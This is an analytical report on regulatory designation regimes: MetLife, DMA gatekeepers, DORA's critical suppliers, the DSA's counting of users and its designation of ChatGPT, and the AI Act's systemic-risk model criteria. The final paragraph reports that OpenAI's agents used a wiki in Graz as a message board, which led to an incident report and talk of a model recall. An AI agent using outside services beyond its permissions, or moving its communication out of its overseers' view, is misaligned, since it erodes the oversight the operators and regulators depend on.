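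The Commission can also designate a company whose service falls below the thresholds, as it can with AI models that fall below the AI Act's threshold for training compute. It did so in April 2024 with iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets, which had eleven times the required number of business users but slightly too few consumers. The Commission found that consumers were reluctant to switch to other tablets, that businesses could not ignore such a large and lucrative group of customers, and that user numbers would probably rise. If meeting both thresholds had been mandatory, the Commission could not have designated iPadOS, however far it exceeded one of them.

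### Technology suppliers to finance: filters, then assessment

Banks and insurers rent much of their computing from the same few companies, so one supplier's outage could interrupt many of them at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three EU supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities designate "critical" suppliers and oversee them directly. The authorities must consider four criteria:

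- the effect on financial services if the supplier suffered a large-scale failure
- the importance of the financial firms that depend on it
- whether those firms use it for critical or important functions
- how hard it would be to replace

The authorities first apply these criteria through quantitative filters, such as the share of a given type of financial firm, by number and by assets, that relies on the supplier. They then examine the remaining suppliers more closely. Most of the data come from registers in which financial firms must record their technology contracts, so the authorities do not have to depend on a supplier's own account of its importance. A supplier has six weeks to object to a provisional finding, and a supplier they have not designated can ask them to do so.

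The first list, published on 18 November 2025, contained 19 suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as the software company SAP, the financial data provider Bloomberg and the telecommunications company Orange. A list based only on the size of cloud businesses would have missed some of them. DORA comes closer than the other regimes to measuring dependence, which is much of what matters when thousands of businesses build on one AI model. But no court has yet tested its method in a major case. Suppliers also have less reason to fight designation than a large capital requirement, because designation brings oversight and recommendations.

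### Why MetLife won and ByteDance lost

Both companies argued that a regulator had exaggerated their importance, but they faced different burdens of proof. The American Council had to build a case against MetLife from a list of open-ended considerations, and the judge could look for gaps in it. The European Commission could start from numbers that ByteDance did not dispute, so ByteDance had to produce arguments strong enough to cast clear doubt on the presumption. A company with a good argument can still succeed, as Samsung did, but uncertainty works in favour of designation.

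MetLife also won because the Council had broken its own rules by disregarding the chance of failure. The Basel Committee disregards it too, but says so openly. The Council might well have been able to do the same if its guidance had said so from the start, or if it had announced and justified a change. Companies can hold an authority to a detailed published method in court, but if the method is vague, they can complain that its decisions are arbitrary. The safest course is for the authority to promise only the analysis it is prepared to carry out.

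The ruling on losses is more demanding because the judge wanted the Council to connect MetLife's size and links to actual damage elsewhere. For an insurer, this means estimating how much each creditor would recover, which is difficult but possible. For an AI model, it could be close to impossible because there are few comparable failures to learn from. A legislature could avoid this problem by specifying what the authority has to prove. For example, the law could require evidence that many hospitals depend on a system and could not replace it within a week. The authority can collect that evidence, whereas it would have to defend a forecast to prove a threat to society.

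These lessons are limited because MetLife won before a single trial judge, and American and European courts review regulators differently. The cost ruling in particular may not apply in Europe, where the legislature has already decided that companies above a threshold should normally take on the extra duties.

### Delay and lobbying

The table compares how long authorities took in five cases. The starting points vary, but the differences in duration are large enough to be informative.

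| Decision | Start | Decision or publication | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetLife | July 2013, when the last stage of review began | December 2014 | 17 months |
| TikTok under the DMA | July 2023, when ByteDance reported its figures | September 2023 | 2 months |
| iPadOS under the DMA | September 2023, when the investigation opened | April 2024 | 8 months |
| First DORA list | April 2025, when the registers were due | November 2025 | 7 months |
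| 2025 G-SIB list | June 2025, when the data checks began | November 2025 | 5 months |

The American Council spent 17 months on one company, while the three European authorities assessed a whole industry in seven. The iPadOS investigation took about four times as long as the TikTok decision, though the Commission applied the same law in both. Most of the difference comes from the presumption that applies above the thresholds, where the Commission needs to respond only to the arguments a company raises instead of investigating the market itself, as it must below them.

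Longer procedures also give companies and governments more opportunities to apply pressure, but speed alone does not prevent lobbying. The Basel procedure is quick, and it still produced an adjustment that saved capital for one large French bank. In such cases, companies and governments can lobby over the method instead of the individual decision, and a small change in a definition can look technical and attract little attention. The asymmetric burden of proof offered little protection here because the Committee had agreed to the change as a group.

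Even so, some features of the European adjustment limited the damage. A bank's gain could not exceed one bucket, and no bank could use the adjustment to leave the list. The formula was also public, so critics could calculate who benefited and by how much, and Risk.net did so every year. An unexplained decision to leave BNP Paribas in the second bucket would have been much harder to challenge. The consultation that the Committee opened in October 2026 at least gives outsiders a chance to comment, which they did not have in 2022.

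### Is discretion worth having?

The case for discretion is that indicators cover only the dangers foreseen when they were written. When a new danger appears, an authority with no discretion has to wait for a new law. A user threshold would miss an AI agent that runs a power grid for a dozen users, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch thousands of harmless products. An authority has to be able to designate such an agent on its own judgment. iPadOS is a milder example of the same problem. Discretion also makes it harder for a company to avoid designation by staying just below a published number.

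But an authority with discretion can also choose to do nothing. The American Council has broad powers and a list of considerations that could cover almost any financial danger. Yet it designated only four companies in its first decade, and none of them was still designated by the end of that decade. Some had shrunk or changed enough to justify their release, but shifts in guidance between administrations suggest that politics mattered too. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission would not have had the same freedom with a platform that had 45 million users. Discretion also makes it harder for firms to prepare.

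The two arguments apply to different decisions. The example of an agent with a dozen users and control of a power grid is a reason to let an authority designate below a threshold, while the American record is a reason not to make designation above it optional. The DMA comes close to this division. Companies that meet its numerical thresholds are normally designated, and the Commission must justify any addition with a full investigation. A company can avoid designation for a service above the thresholds, as happened with Gmail and Bing, but it has to make the case. This method works only if the numbers are good enough to justify designation by default. User counts probably are for marketplaces and social networks, but nobody has yet shown that any single number is good enough for AI agents.

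## How does the EU count users to designate a very large platform, and what happened with ChatGPT?

To designate a service under the DSA, the European Commission decides whether it is an online platform or an online search engine and checks whether it reaches the threshold of 45 million monthly users. Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat disputed the Commission's count. OpenAI reported far more than 45 million users for ChatGPT, so nobody disputed that it met the threshold, but the Commission took ten months to designate it as a search engine.

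### The two-part test

An online platform stores information that its users supply and makes it available to the public, as social networks, app stores and marketplaces do. An online search engine lets people enter a query and search "in principle, all websites", in the DSA's words. A film service that licenses its whole catalogue does neither, so the Commission could not designate it however many subscribers it had.

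The threshold of 45 million is 10% of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population grows or shrinks by at least 5%. Every six months, all but the smallest services must publish their average number of monthly active users, which the DSA calls "recipients", over the previous six months. A video app with 40, 42, 44, 46, 50 and 54 million users in successive months averages 46 million and meets the threshold, even though it had fewer than 45 million users in half the months. An app with 100 million users in one month and 30 million in each of the other five averages about 42 million, which falls below the threshold.

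The Commission can rely on the published figure, on data that it or a national regulator requests, or on any other information it has. For the three services it designated in August 2026, it used the companies' own figures. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the methods behind them. The counting method matters most near the threshold. The gaming platform Roblox declared 46.6 million users, so a method that counted 4% fewer people would have kept it off the list.

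A designated service has four months from notification to meet its additional duties. The Commission must end a designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year. It ended Stripchat's on 27 May 2025, about 17 months after designating it, and the additional duties stopped applying four months later. Because leaving the list takes longer than joining it, a service with about 45 million users does not keep moving on and off.

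### Who counts as an active recipient

A person counts as an active recipient of a platform if they ask it to host information or if they see information it hosts. In the Zalando case, the EU's General Court held that a platform cannot leave out people who saw its content merely because they have no account, bought nothing, refused cookies or had been inactive for a while. Someone who visits a marketplace once in a month without buying anything adds as much to that month's total as someone who shops there every day. For a search engine, the person must enter a query and see results.

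Platforms can exclude accidental visits in which the person saw no hosted information. They should also exclude, "where possible", automated visitors such as programs that copy pages or compare prices. According to Garot, the court noted that the minimum length of a visit can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service and how people use it. If most of a site's visitors leave within half a minute, the choice of minimum could decide whether the site meets the threshold.

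Companies must also avoid counting the same person twice, but they may not track or profile people to do so. Someone who visits from a phone, a tablet and an office computer without logging in may therefore be counted as three people.

The General Court accepted that some companies would overestimate their users as a result. It thought this harmless for designation, because the duties are the same at 70 million users as at 80 million. Underestimates, in its view, would defeat the law's purpose. This reasoning is convincing for services far above the threshold but less so for those close to it. A platform with 40 million real users that counted 15% of them twice would report 46 million and take on all the additional duties.

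### The challenges in court

*Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) records the status of the challenges to designation as of October 2026. The table covers the three challenges that the General Court has decided, along with two disputes over supervisory fees.

| Company | Main argument | General Court | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zalando | Only people who saw other sellers' goods should count, and user numbers do not identify dangerous platforms | Lost, 3 September 2025 | Zalando's appeal is pending |
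| Amazon | The threshold and duties breach fundamental rights | Lost, 19 November 2025 | Appeals by Amazon and the Commission are pending |
| Stripchat | The Commission counted too many users | Lost, 14 October 2026 | Its designation had already ended |
| Meta and TikTok | The Commission had no proper legal basis for its counting method | Won, 10 September 2025 | The Commission has appealed |

Pornhub's challenge is also pending. The court removed those of two other pornography sites, XNXX and XVideos, from its register in February 2026.

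Zalando sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers in its Partner Programme. The site counts as an online platform only for the partners' goods, because Zalando itself supplies the information about its own stock. More than 83 million people a month used the whole site, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025). Zalando argued for a count of about 30 million, based on the value of the partners' sales. The Commission counted everyone, because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen partners' products. Customers could not always tell whose product they were viewing either. When Zalando and a partner sold the same item, both used one product page, and the seller's name appeared only after the customer had chosen a size or other details.

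The court agreed with the Commission, and it was probably right about the number, because sales are a poor guide to what people see. Zalando's figures suggest that partners accounted for about 36% of sales. If each product a visitor views has a 36% chance of coming from a partner, a visitor who views two products has a 59% chance of seeing at least one partner's product, which gives 49 million people. If visitors view five products each, the figure is 74 million. These numbers are rough, because real shoppers do not choose products at random, but they show that the site could easily have passed 45 million.

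The court's approach to missing data is more debatable, because it lets the Commission assume the highest possible count if a company cannot separate its users. This gives companies a reason to keep good records, and nobody else could collect the data, but it also disadvantages a company that keeps little data, perhaps to protect its customers' privacy. Zalando's appeal has six grounds, including claims that the court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026). Zalando also claims that the court's broad view of third-party content could bring media companies and supermarkets under the DSA, according to Retail Gazette's *Zalando escalates DSA dispute to EU Court of Justice* (2025).

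Zalando wanted a qualitative test, which could distinguish a fashion shop from a social network with the same number of users, since the shop is unlikely to threaten elections. The court answered that large marketplaces can expose a significant part of the EU's population to dangerous or illegal products. A practical objection to the test is that the Commission would have to establish what harm each platform might do before designating it, much as the American Council had to with MetLife. Under the user threshold, Zalando can say little about elections in its risk assessment, but it still has to pay for audits and supervision.

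Amazon challenged the legality of the threshold itself, arguing that the rule and the duties attached to it infringed its freedom to conduct a business, its property rights, equality before the law, freedom of expression and the protection of confidential information. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025), the General Court accepted that the duties could be expensive and technically complex but found them justified because platforms with more than 45 million users may expose a large number of people to illegal content. It also found that the legislature was free to treat marketplaces like other large platforms.

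The judgment provides limited support for the 45 million threshold, because the court gave the legislature broad discretion and looked only for a manifest error. It did not have to decide whether 45 million was the best threshold or whether the number of users was the best indicator, and it could probably have upheld 30 million or 60 million with the same reasoning.

While its case was under way, Amazon won a temporary order that delayed its duty to publish information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned the order. A company that challenges its designation should therefore expect to comply while its case is pending.

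Stripchat's operator, Technius, reported 31.8 million monthly users, while the Commission put the number at about 62 million, according to Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA*. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-speech organisation that intervened in support of the Commission, explained that both figures were based on estimates from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic. Technius had reduced the estimates by a "bounce rate", the proportion of visits that end after a single page, which removed about half the users.

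Some bounces are accidents, and the court had accepted in Zalando's case that platforms may leave out accidental visits. But a bounce does not prove that the person saw nothing, because a visitor can see a good deal on one page. *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* (Brandstätter, 2025) reported that Technius also argued that newer data showed the Commission should never have designated the site. Technius lost, although the headnotes of the judgment, reproduced in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), indicate that it still had a legal interest in a ruling after its designation had ended.

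### One counting method for fees and designation

Designated services share the cost of their supervision through an annual fee. To set the fees for 2023, the Commission used user estimates from Similarweb and SensorTower, which measures app use, instead of the companies' own figures. It processed the estimates in the same way for every service and attached a description of the method to each company's fee decision.

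In the General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), TikTok argued that the Commission should have set fees using the user figures that companies report under the DSA, and asked for more information if it doubted them. TikTok said the Commission's own method had created a second user count that differed from the one used for designation. The Commission replied that fees and designation serve different purposes. It said that companies had used different methods, some had claimed confidentiality, and it could not make their figures comparable in the time available.

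The court allowed the Commission to use a common method and outside estimates. A service's fee depends on how its user count compares with other services' counts, so consistency matters more than the absolute number. If one company counted every visitor and a competitor of the same size counted only visits of 45 seconds or more, the first would pay part of the second's share. Designation, however, depends on the absolute number.

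TikTok won because the Commission had set out its counting method in the wrong legal form, an annex to individual decisions. The court held that "active recipients" must have the same meaning throughout the DSA and that the counting method is an essential part of the fee. The Commission therefore had to put the method in a delegated act, a supplementary law on which it must consult national experts and to which the European Parliament and the Council can object. An annex avoids that scrutiny. The court reached the same result in Meta's case.

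The Commission does not have to refund the fees for now. The court kept the annulled decisions in effect until the Commission corrects the problem, which it must do within 12 months of the judgments becoming final. MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reported that the Commission has appealed both rulings, so the 12 months have not begun, although some accounts count them from September 2025. According to Garot, the Commission had not adopted a delegated act on how to count users for designation by the end of July 2026. It may not need a new one, because the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that it could add the method to its existing regulation on fees.

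The Commission's original proposal for the DSA would have required it to adopt a method of counting users for designation, but the final text only permits it to do so. Garot reads the fee rulings as in effect restoring the obligation, because the same concept must be measured by the same method. If the Court of Justice agrees, services near the threshold could gain or lose their designation even if their audience stayed the same.

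The Commission defended its approach at the hearing by arguing that a very detailed method could need updating every year as ways of estimating users improve. The court was not persuaded, partly because the DSA itself provides for the method to change with technology. The Commission's argument still has some force for AI services. A method written for websites would have to specify, for instance, whether someone who asks a voice assistant in a car for directions has seen any search results.

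### How ChatGPT came to be a search engine

In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) recall that in 2023, when OpenAI was about to give ChatGPT web access, they explored the option of treating it as a search engine. They also report that since 2024 both the Commission and OpenAI, in its transparency reports, have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of online search engines.

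On 22 October 2025, OpenAI reported an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature, 2.7 times the threshold. Designation was not automatic, and the Commission said only that it was "assessing" the figure and that large AI models could come under the DSA if companies integrated them into another service, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. By early 2026 the Commission was moving towards designation and hoped to finish in the first quarter, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. The Commission missed that target by five months.

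Meanwhile, the debate was over which DSA category ChatGPT belonged in. A traditional search engine gives people a list of websites, while a chatbot composes an answer and may not consult any website. The EU also wrote the DSA before conversational AI became popular, as the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out. But ChatGPT can search the web in response to a query, and people can set it as their browser's default search tool. In February 2026, *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argued for classifying it as both a search engine and a platform.

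Whether ChatGPT counts as a platform or a search engine could affect OpenAI's liability for illegal material. Hosting services, which include online platforms, are generally not liable for illegal material that their users store with them until they know about it. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the platform label would have given OpenAI access to this protection. The protection would suit ChatGPT poorly, because the model writes its answers itself. OpenAI could still try to claim it under the search-engine label if courts agree with Lorente and Gardhouse, who consider search engines to be hosting services too.

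The search engine label may even help OpenAI get search data from Google. In July 2026 the Commission required Google to share this data with rivals under the Digital Markets Act, and chatbots with search functions can qualify if they meet that law's definition of a search engine, according to Search Engine Journal. Although the Commission applied the label under a separate law, it may make it easier for OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT qualifies. Vermeulen and Lemoine also see a risk for OpenAI, because the Digital Markets Act regulates search engines that act as gatekeepers.

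OpenAI reported 159.1 million users for the six months to March 2026, almost a third more than it had reported in October and equal to more than a third of the EU's population. That places ChatGPT between the two search engines already on the list, Google Search with 364 million users and Microsoft's Bing with 119 million.

The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. The Commission said in its announcement that ChatGPT is an AI system that can respond to users' prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine".

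Reports of the compliance date differ. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, PPC Land gives the end of December, and the European Commission gives January 2027. According to GRC Report, the Commission apparently updated its announcement the day after publishing it, which may explain the earliest date. A four-month period counted from 31 August would end on 31 December, but the period starts when the company receives the decision, which can be later. TikTok, for example, received its 2023 decision a day after the Commission adopted it.

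The ten months between OpenAI's October figure and the designation show the limits of a numerical threshold. The threshold worked well, since OpenAI published a number and nobody disputed it. The delay came from fitting a new product into one of two categories written for older ones, platforms and search engines, and the service gained nearly 40 million users in the meantime. ChatGPT had a search feature, but an agent that only operates software on its user's behalf, such as one that files tax returns, might fit neither category. If so, the Commission could not designate it under the DSA, however many users it had.

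### What remains unsettled about the chat function

"Hybrid service" means that ChatGPT can be a search engine even though it does other things. It is unclear from the phrase whether the additional duties cover those other things. If someone asks about the side effects of a medicine, ChatGPT might search the web and draw its answer from websites, or the model might produce one from its training alone, and the two answers can look much the same.

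Stan takes the narrow view that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information and not the part that converses. Earlier decisions offer some support for this view. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages. In January 2026 the Commission designated WhatsApp on the basis of 51.7 million users of Channels, a feature for public broadcasts. The ChatGPT count also fits the narrow view, because the 159.1 million are users of its search feature, whom Vermeulen and Lemoine describe as only part of ChatGPT's users in the EU.

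A broader view relies on the DSA's wording, which requires providers to assess risks from their service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is such a system. The Commission's announcement gives this view some support. In it, the Commission claims powers to investigate the functionalities behind the designated services and any related system "where applicable", but that qualifier leaves open whether the chat function is included.

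One practical reason to prefer the broader view is that some of the risks OpenAI must assess, such as harm to users' mental well-being, seem more likely to arise in long personal conversations than in web searches. A risk assessment that left out those conversations would miss much of what worries people about chatbots. Search and conversation would also be hard to separate technically if the same model handles both.

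The broader view has a legal weakness, however. If one feature with enough users brings every connected feature under the additional duties, the definitions of "platform" and "search engine" limit very little. If a company added a small search box to an accounting program, regulators could treat the whole program as part of a search engine. Courts may well want a closer connection between features than a shared app or model.

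Even on the narrow view, the Commission could examine much of the underlying AI without bringing every use of it under the DSA. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that a model's training data and the way it ranks and cites sources affect the quality of its search answers, so the risk assessment should cover them. OpenAI's first risk assessment should show which uses the company considers covered, and the Commission can then challenge that position.

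### What a user count leaves out

The number of users is a reasonable proxy for possible harm on a video platform, because a dangerous video generally does more damage if more people watch it. For an AI agent, the number and severity of its actions matter more, and a count of active recipients measures neither.

A shopping assistant that shows one list of gift ideas a month to each of 50 million people would produce 50 million lists a month. A bookkeeping agent that makes 500 payments a month for each of 200,000 businesses would make 100 million payments, but even if every business counted as one user, it would have less than half a percent of the users needed for designation. A faulty payment could leave a small firm unable to pay its staff, while a faulty list might lead to a disappointing present. More careful counting by the agent's provider would not help, because the 200,000 figure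 is correct.

The count also leaves out people who are affected by a system but never use it. An agent that screens rental applications for 5,000 landlords might reject a hundred thousand people, none of whom has used it. The DSA has a similar gap for platforms, where a false rumour can harm someone who has no account. But a platform's harm spreads at least partly through its audience. The number of landlords using the screening agent is a poor guide to how many applicants there are or how much a rejection harms them.

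A user count would still identify some important agents. A consumer assistant with 159 million users probably carries out many actions if it can act at all. The count is also easy to produce, public and tested in court. It works as a first filter for popular consumer products but works badly for agents sold to businesses, where a few customers can authorise a very large number of actions.

Agents could also distort the counts of ordinary services. A platform should leave out automated visitors where it can, which made sense when most were programs copying pages. An agent that buys shoes for its owner is also automated, but it acts for a real customer. If the owner never sees the shop, it is doubtful whether anyone was an active recipient. A marketplace whose customers began to send agents could fall below 45 million users and, after a year, lose its designation while selling as many unsafe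 products as before.

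## How does the EU AI Act decide that a model poses systemic risk?

The AI Act automatically classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that they do once training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent, using the seven criteria in Annex XIII. As of late November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have done so, so there is no precedent for how it would apply the criteria.

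### The legal definitions

Under Article 3 of the Act, a risk counts as systemic only if it arises specifically from what the Act calls the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from a model to the businesses that build on it and their customers. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples such as models making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and autonomous models being difficult to control.

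The Act treats a model's capabilities as high-impact if they are at least equal to those on record for the most advanced models of this kind. It does not specify which abilities to consider, how close a model must come to count as a match, or whether "the most advanced" means the best three models or the best twenty.

Much of the evidence for such a comparison comes from the providers. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on providers' criteria and internal knowledge. Providers also decide when they have tested enough, and they do not have to disclose that as a decision. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

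The Act also leaves unclear whether reach alone can make a model a systemic risk. The definition in Article 3 ties the risk to high-impact capabilities, but *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that a significant market impact due to reach can suffice instead. Suppose 30,000 EU businesses use a model with modest capabilities to answer customers' emails. The recital suggests that the European Commission could designate the model, but the provider could object that a model without high-impact capabilities cannot pose a risk specific to them. The recital fits Annex XIII better than the definition does, because two of the annex's seven criteria concern users, but a court may have to settle the question.

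### Classification by capability

The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a model with high-impact capabilities as posing systemic risk without any decision by an authority. The provider has to recognise that its model qualifies and report it. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a platform has no additional duties until the Commission designates it.

The compute presumption makes this self-assessment easier. It applies when a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations such as additions and multiplications. A common estimate for language models is:

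training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, training would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations and exceed the threshold.

The total includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The European Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, whatever their commercial names. If a company uses 8 × 10^24 operations on the main run and another 3 × 10^24 on later improvements, the model passes the threshold during the improvements. A different company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original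 training compute.

Compute is more practical to use than capability because a provider can estimate it before training starts, but it is a rougher guide to what the model can do. The recital calls it only "one of the relevant approximations" and says the Commission should adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. A model trained inefficiently can exceed 10^25 operations and still be less capable than the leading models, while a small model trained on a larger one's output may perform well with far less compute. The small model's provider does not have to count the compute used to train the larger one.

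The European Commission's guidance gives compute more weight than the law does. Article 51 covers any model with high-impact capabilities, so a model that matched the most advanced ones but was trained with only 5 × 10^24 operations would count as posing systemic risk, and its provider would have to report it. But the Commission does not expect providers of models below 10^25 operations to notify it or comply with the safety and security duties unless it has designated their model. In practice, it is up to the Commission to find efficient models and designate them under Annex XIII.

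### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the capability condition, or once the provider knows that it will. This deadline can pass long before the model exists. For example, a company that commits on 1 March to a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations must notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training lasts until summer. If the provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model when it finds out.

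In its notification, the provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The wording resembles the rebuttal in the Digital Markets Act, and the company again bears the burden of proof. It can, for example, submit test results showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. Pointing to good safeguards will generally fail, because the European Commission considers that they make a model's systemic risk acceptable but do not eliminate it. The provider can succeed only if the model would pose no systemic risk even without its safeguards.

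The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition and end only if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer, so the provider must keep complying however long the review takes. The Commission can consider information that arrives after the notification, and it can attach conditions for a later reassessment. This is useful because a provider that notifies before training has no test results to submit.

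### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can open a designation case itself or act on a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on enforcement. In either case it must consider the following criteria, from Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*:

- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the training data
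- (c) the training compute, or substitutes such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training
- (d) the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each type
- (e) test results, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use
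- (f) whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it
- (g) the number of registered end-users

Only criterion (f) contains a number, and its presumption is much weaker than the one for compute. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in the class unless its provider shows otherwise. Reaching 10,000 business users meets only one criterion, and the Commission still has to judge whether the model is equivalent to the most advanced ones.

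The first three criteria overlap heavily. By the formula above, doubling a model's parameters while keeping the same data also doubles its training compute, so a single change affects both (a) and (c). An official who just counted the criteria a model met would give too much weight to the size of the training run.

Annex XIII contains no weights or formula. The recital calls for an "overall assessment", which lets the Commission treat the same criterion as decisive in one case and minor in another. The table uses invented scores out of 100 for two models below the compute threshold to show how much this discretion matters.

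| | Model A, a specialist in operating software | Model B, a popular writing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 30 | 80 |
| Autonomy and tools | 90 | 20 |
| Reach | 15 | 80 |
| Total with equal weights | 45 | 60 |
| Total if autonomy and tools count for 60% and the others for 20% each | 63 | 44 |

B looks more important than A if the weights are equal, but less important if autonomy counts for most of the score. Either ranking would be compatible with the Annex.

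The Commission has less freedom in one respect than the American Council that designated MetLife, because Annex XIII has no clause for "any other risk-related factor". It also has no criterion for how hard a model would be to replace, so an official worried about hospitals that depend on a single model would have to make that argument under the criterion for reach.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, giving objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. By contrast, a platform designated under the DSA loses its designation automatically after a year below 45 million users.

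The Commission can also change the rules through delegated acts. It says it must amend the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and may add further thresholds. For Annex XIII, its power covers "specifying and updating" the criteria, which probably allows it to define how much autonomy is enough. A provider could argue that only the legislature may take the bigger step of turning the whole list into a weighted score.

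### Are open criteria a good idea?

The usual argument for discretion is that nobody can foresee every danger, and it is particularly strong for AI models. According to the recital, a model's full capabilities may become clear only after release, when other companies start to work with it. A fixed formula would also have needed a weight for tool use before anyone had much experience of models using tools.

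Providers object that they cannot predict whether a model will be judged to pose systemic risk. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* points out that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines offer indicative criteria but no exhaustive method for determining systemic risk. Companies have also argued that the classification is hard to interpret, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. This matters because the duties apply all at once. A start-up with a model at 6 × 10^24 operations cannot calculate whether its next 5,000 business customers, or a new feature that lets the model control a web browser, would trigger designation.

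This objection has less force for the largest developers, whose models exceed the compute threshold anyway. It is also weaker because, under the Commission's guidance, a provider below the threshold has no systemic-risk duties until it receives a decision, so it cannot breach them by wrongly guessing whether its model will be designated. The provider risks a sudden future cost, which is unpleasant for a small company, but not a retrospective penalty.

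The Commission is free not to designate a model, just as the US Financial Stability Oversight Council is free not to designate a nonbank. With open criteria and no benchmark, the public would also struggle to show that the Commission had neglected a case.

Keeping the criteria open still seems right for models below the threshold, because they are meant to catch cases that the threshold misses. But the Commission could make the criteria far more predictable without adopting a formula, by publishing worked examples of models it would and would not designate and giving full reasons for its first decisions. It has promised more clarification, and its in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, has already coordinated six expert reports on categorising models (*New JRC collection*, 2025).

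### Autonomy and tool use

The European Commission says, based on criterion (e), that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designation. The Commission would therefore not need high values on every criterion to designate a model. Model A in the table could be designated largely for what it can do by itself, despite its small training run and few customers.

The Commission's statement matters only for models not already classed as posing systemic risk. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is normally in that class, whatever it is used for. The statement therefore has most practical effect on models below that threshold that are trained to operate software, which could become common in business agents.

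However, the statement does little to help such providers plan. The Commission has not explained how much autonomy would be decisive, or whether a model must have access to tools or only be able to use them. This matters because a model that can operate a payment system does so only when someone connects it to one. The statement also appears in a list of frequently asked questions, which does not bind the courts, and the Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

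### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had to comply with the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because the Commission treats all versions from one training run as a single model, this longer deadline can also cover a version released today under a new name.

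The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. If these are not enough, it has formal powers to demand information, test models, order measures to reduce risks and issue fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

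The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

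On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. The Act's rules for models require only providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, so the filing suggests that OpenAI accepts that at least one of its models is in that class. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned the power to recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

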